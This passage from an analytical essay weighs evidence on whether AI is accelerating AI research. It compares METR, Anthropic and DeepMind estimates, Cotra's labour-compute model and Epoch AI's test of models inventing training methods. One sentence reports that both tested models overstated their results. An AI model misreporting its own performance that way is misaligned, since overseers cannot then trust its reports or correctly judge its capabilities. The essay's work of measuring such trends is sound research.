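| METR, November | Log-perplexity on OpenAI's code | OpenAI's, before RL | Since February 2026, compared with 2022–2025 | OpenAI chose and published the figures | About seven times as fast, perhaps while catching up |
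| METR, November | AECI | Anthropic's, including unreleased ones | Since October 2025, compared with the period before | METR saw internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence | About twice as fast, perhaps with a jump |
| Google DeepMind, October | Its own index | Google's | Up to October 2026 | The company | None |

The results differ in metric, company and period, so they don't contradict each other. An analyst can sometimes hold two of these fixed. Within OpenAI, for example, the loss was nearly flat from 2023 to 2025 while benchmark scores rose. The company and period are the same, so the difference comes from the metric.

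*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) breaks the ECI down by developer. OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's did so in late 2025. The industry's best score sped up only once, because OpenAI held the lead after its acceleration and Anthropic later caught up. Anthropic's doubling may therefore be the effect of reasoning models arriving late at the company, and the two doublings don't amount to a fourfold acceleration for AI as a whole.

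This objection is serious, but the public evidence isn't enough to settle it. METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration, and thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons, along with other evidence.

The choice of analysis also affects whether progress appears to cross a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, which applies when AI plausibly makes progress twice as fast as its fastest earlier sustained rate. An estimate of 1.1 would be well below that threshold, and 2.9 would be well above it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the company's models had already crossed an early warning threshold in July. On 10 November, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from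 future models.

### Can AI automate AI research?

The claim that AI can automate AI research is a good test of the earlier steps, because people support it with very different numbers.

The purpose, in words that a researcher in 2015 would have understood, is to find ways of getting more ability out of the same amount of computing power. Human researchers have always served that purpose, with help from programs that search automatically for good settings. "Training methods invented by AI" would start at zero, but "training methods invented by anyone" has a history. These are some candidate metrics:

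| Metric | Available evidence | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Code per person per day | Eight times as much at Anthropic as before AI, by July 2026 | More code need not mean more discoveries |
| Researchers' own estimates of their speed-up | About 12-fold at Anthropic | Informal and hard to check |
| Time needed to train a small model to a fixed standard | A public contest, the NanoGPT speedrun, with human and AI contributions | Small models may not behave like large ones, and failed ideas leave no record |
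| Gain from a method that AI invents, as a share of the gain from a human one | 15% and 2% in a test by Epoch AI | One task and no earlier values |
| Pace of overall AI progress | About twice as fast at Anthropic | Computing power and hiring also affect it |

The amount of code written is the easiest measure to count and probably the least informative. Google DeepMind reported no acceleration at a time when AI wrote most of its production code. Thomas Kwa argues in a METR note that the eightfold increase in code at Anthropic implies that coding tools more than doubled what each researcher could achieve, but his estimate depends on an economic model of how code contributes to research.

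*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains how a 12-fold speed-up for researchers is compatible with a doubled pace of AI progress. AI progress comes from better methods and more computing power. Suppose each had been contributing 1 unit a year. To double the total from 2 to 4 while computing power still contributes 1, better methods must contribute 3, so researchers have to improve methods three times as fast.

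Researchers also need computing power for their experiments. Cotra assumes that this matters about as much as their labour does:

rate of new methods ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

Tripling the rate with the same computing power then takes nine times as much labour. Cotra gives a range of four to nine times, which she raises to about ten because discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones. Her result is close to the 12-fold speed-up that Anthropic's staff report, but it depends on the square root. If labour mattered three times as much as computing power, tripling the rate would take only about 4.3 times as much labour.

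Cotra adds that if each acceleration causes the next, a naive extrapolation predicts superintelligence within a year. Output would then not have time to double over four years first, so Christiano's test would fail.

The share of research that AI can do is another tempting metric, and it can hide a coming leap. If AI did its share instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, then:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − share automated)

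Automating half of the work doubles its speed, automating 90% makes the work 10 times as fast, and automating 99% makes it 100 times as fast. Going from 90% to 99% therefore matters far more than automating the first half. In practice, waiting for experiments would limit the gain.

Before judging the claim, the analyst should decide whether "automate" means helping researchers or replacing them. If it means replacing them, the main metric could be how much AI systems improve a training method without human help, compared with what people achieved on the same problem. Matching the human gain would support the claim, and falling far short would count against it.

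Epoch AI ran a test of this kind in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen, and let them run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. METR's staff also asked models to design new evaluations and, according to Newsroom America, considered none of them useful.

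These results are evidence against the claim that AI can replace researchers, at least at inventing methods and designing evaluations. They don't conflict with METR's estimate for Anthropic, where people still direct the work. The analyst can't express either of Epoch AI's percentages as a jump in years because there are no comparable scores from earlier models.

Repeating the test would show a trend, but the same problem can't be used for long. Two newer models did better on it, though they already had information about the human method. Each new round needs a method that researchers have found but not yet published, and the analyst has to check that the problems are about equally hard.
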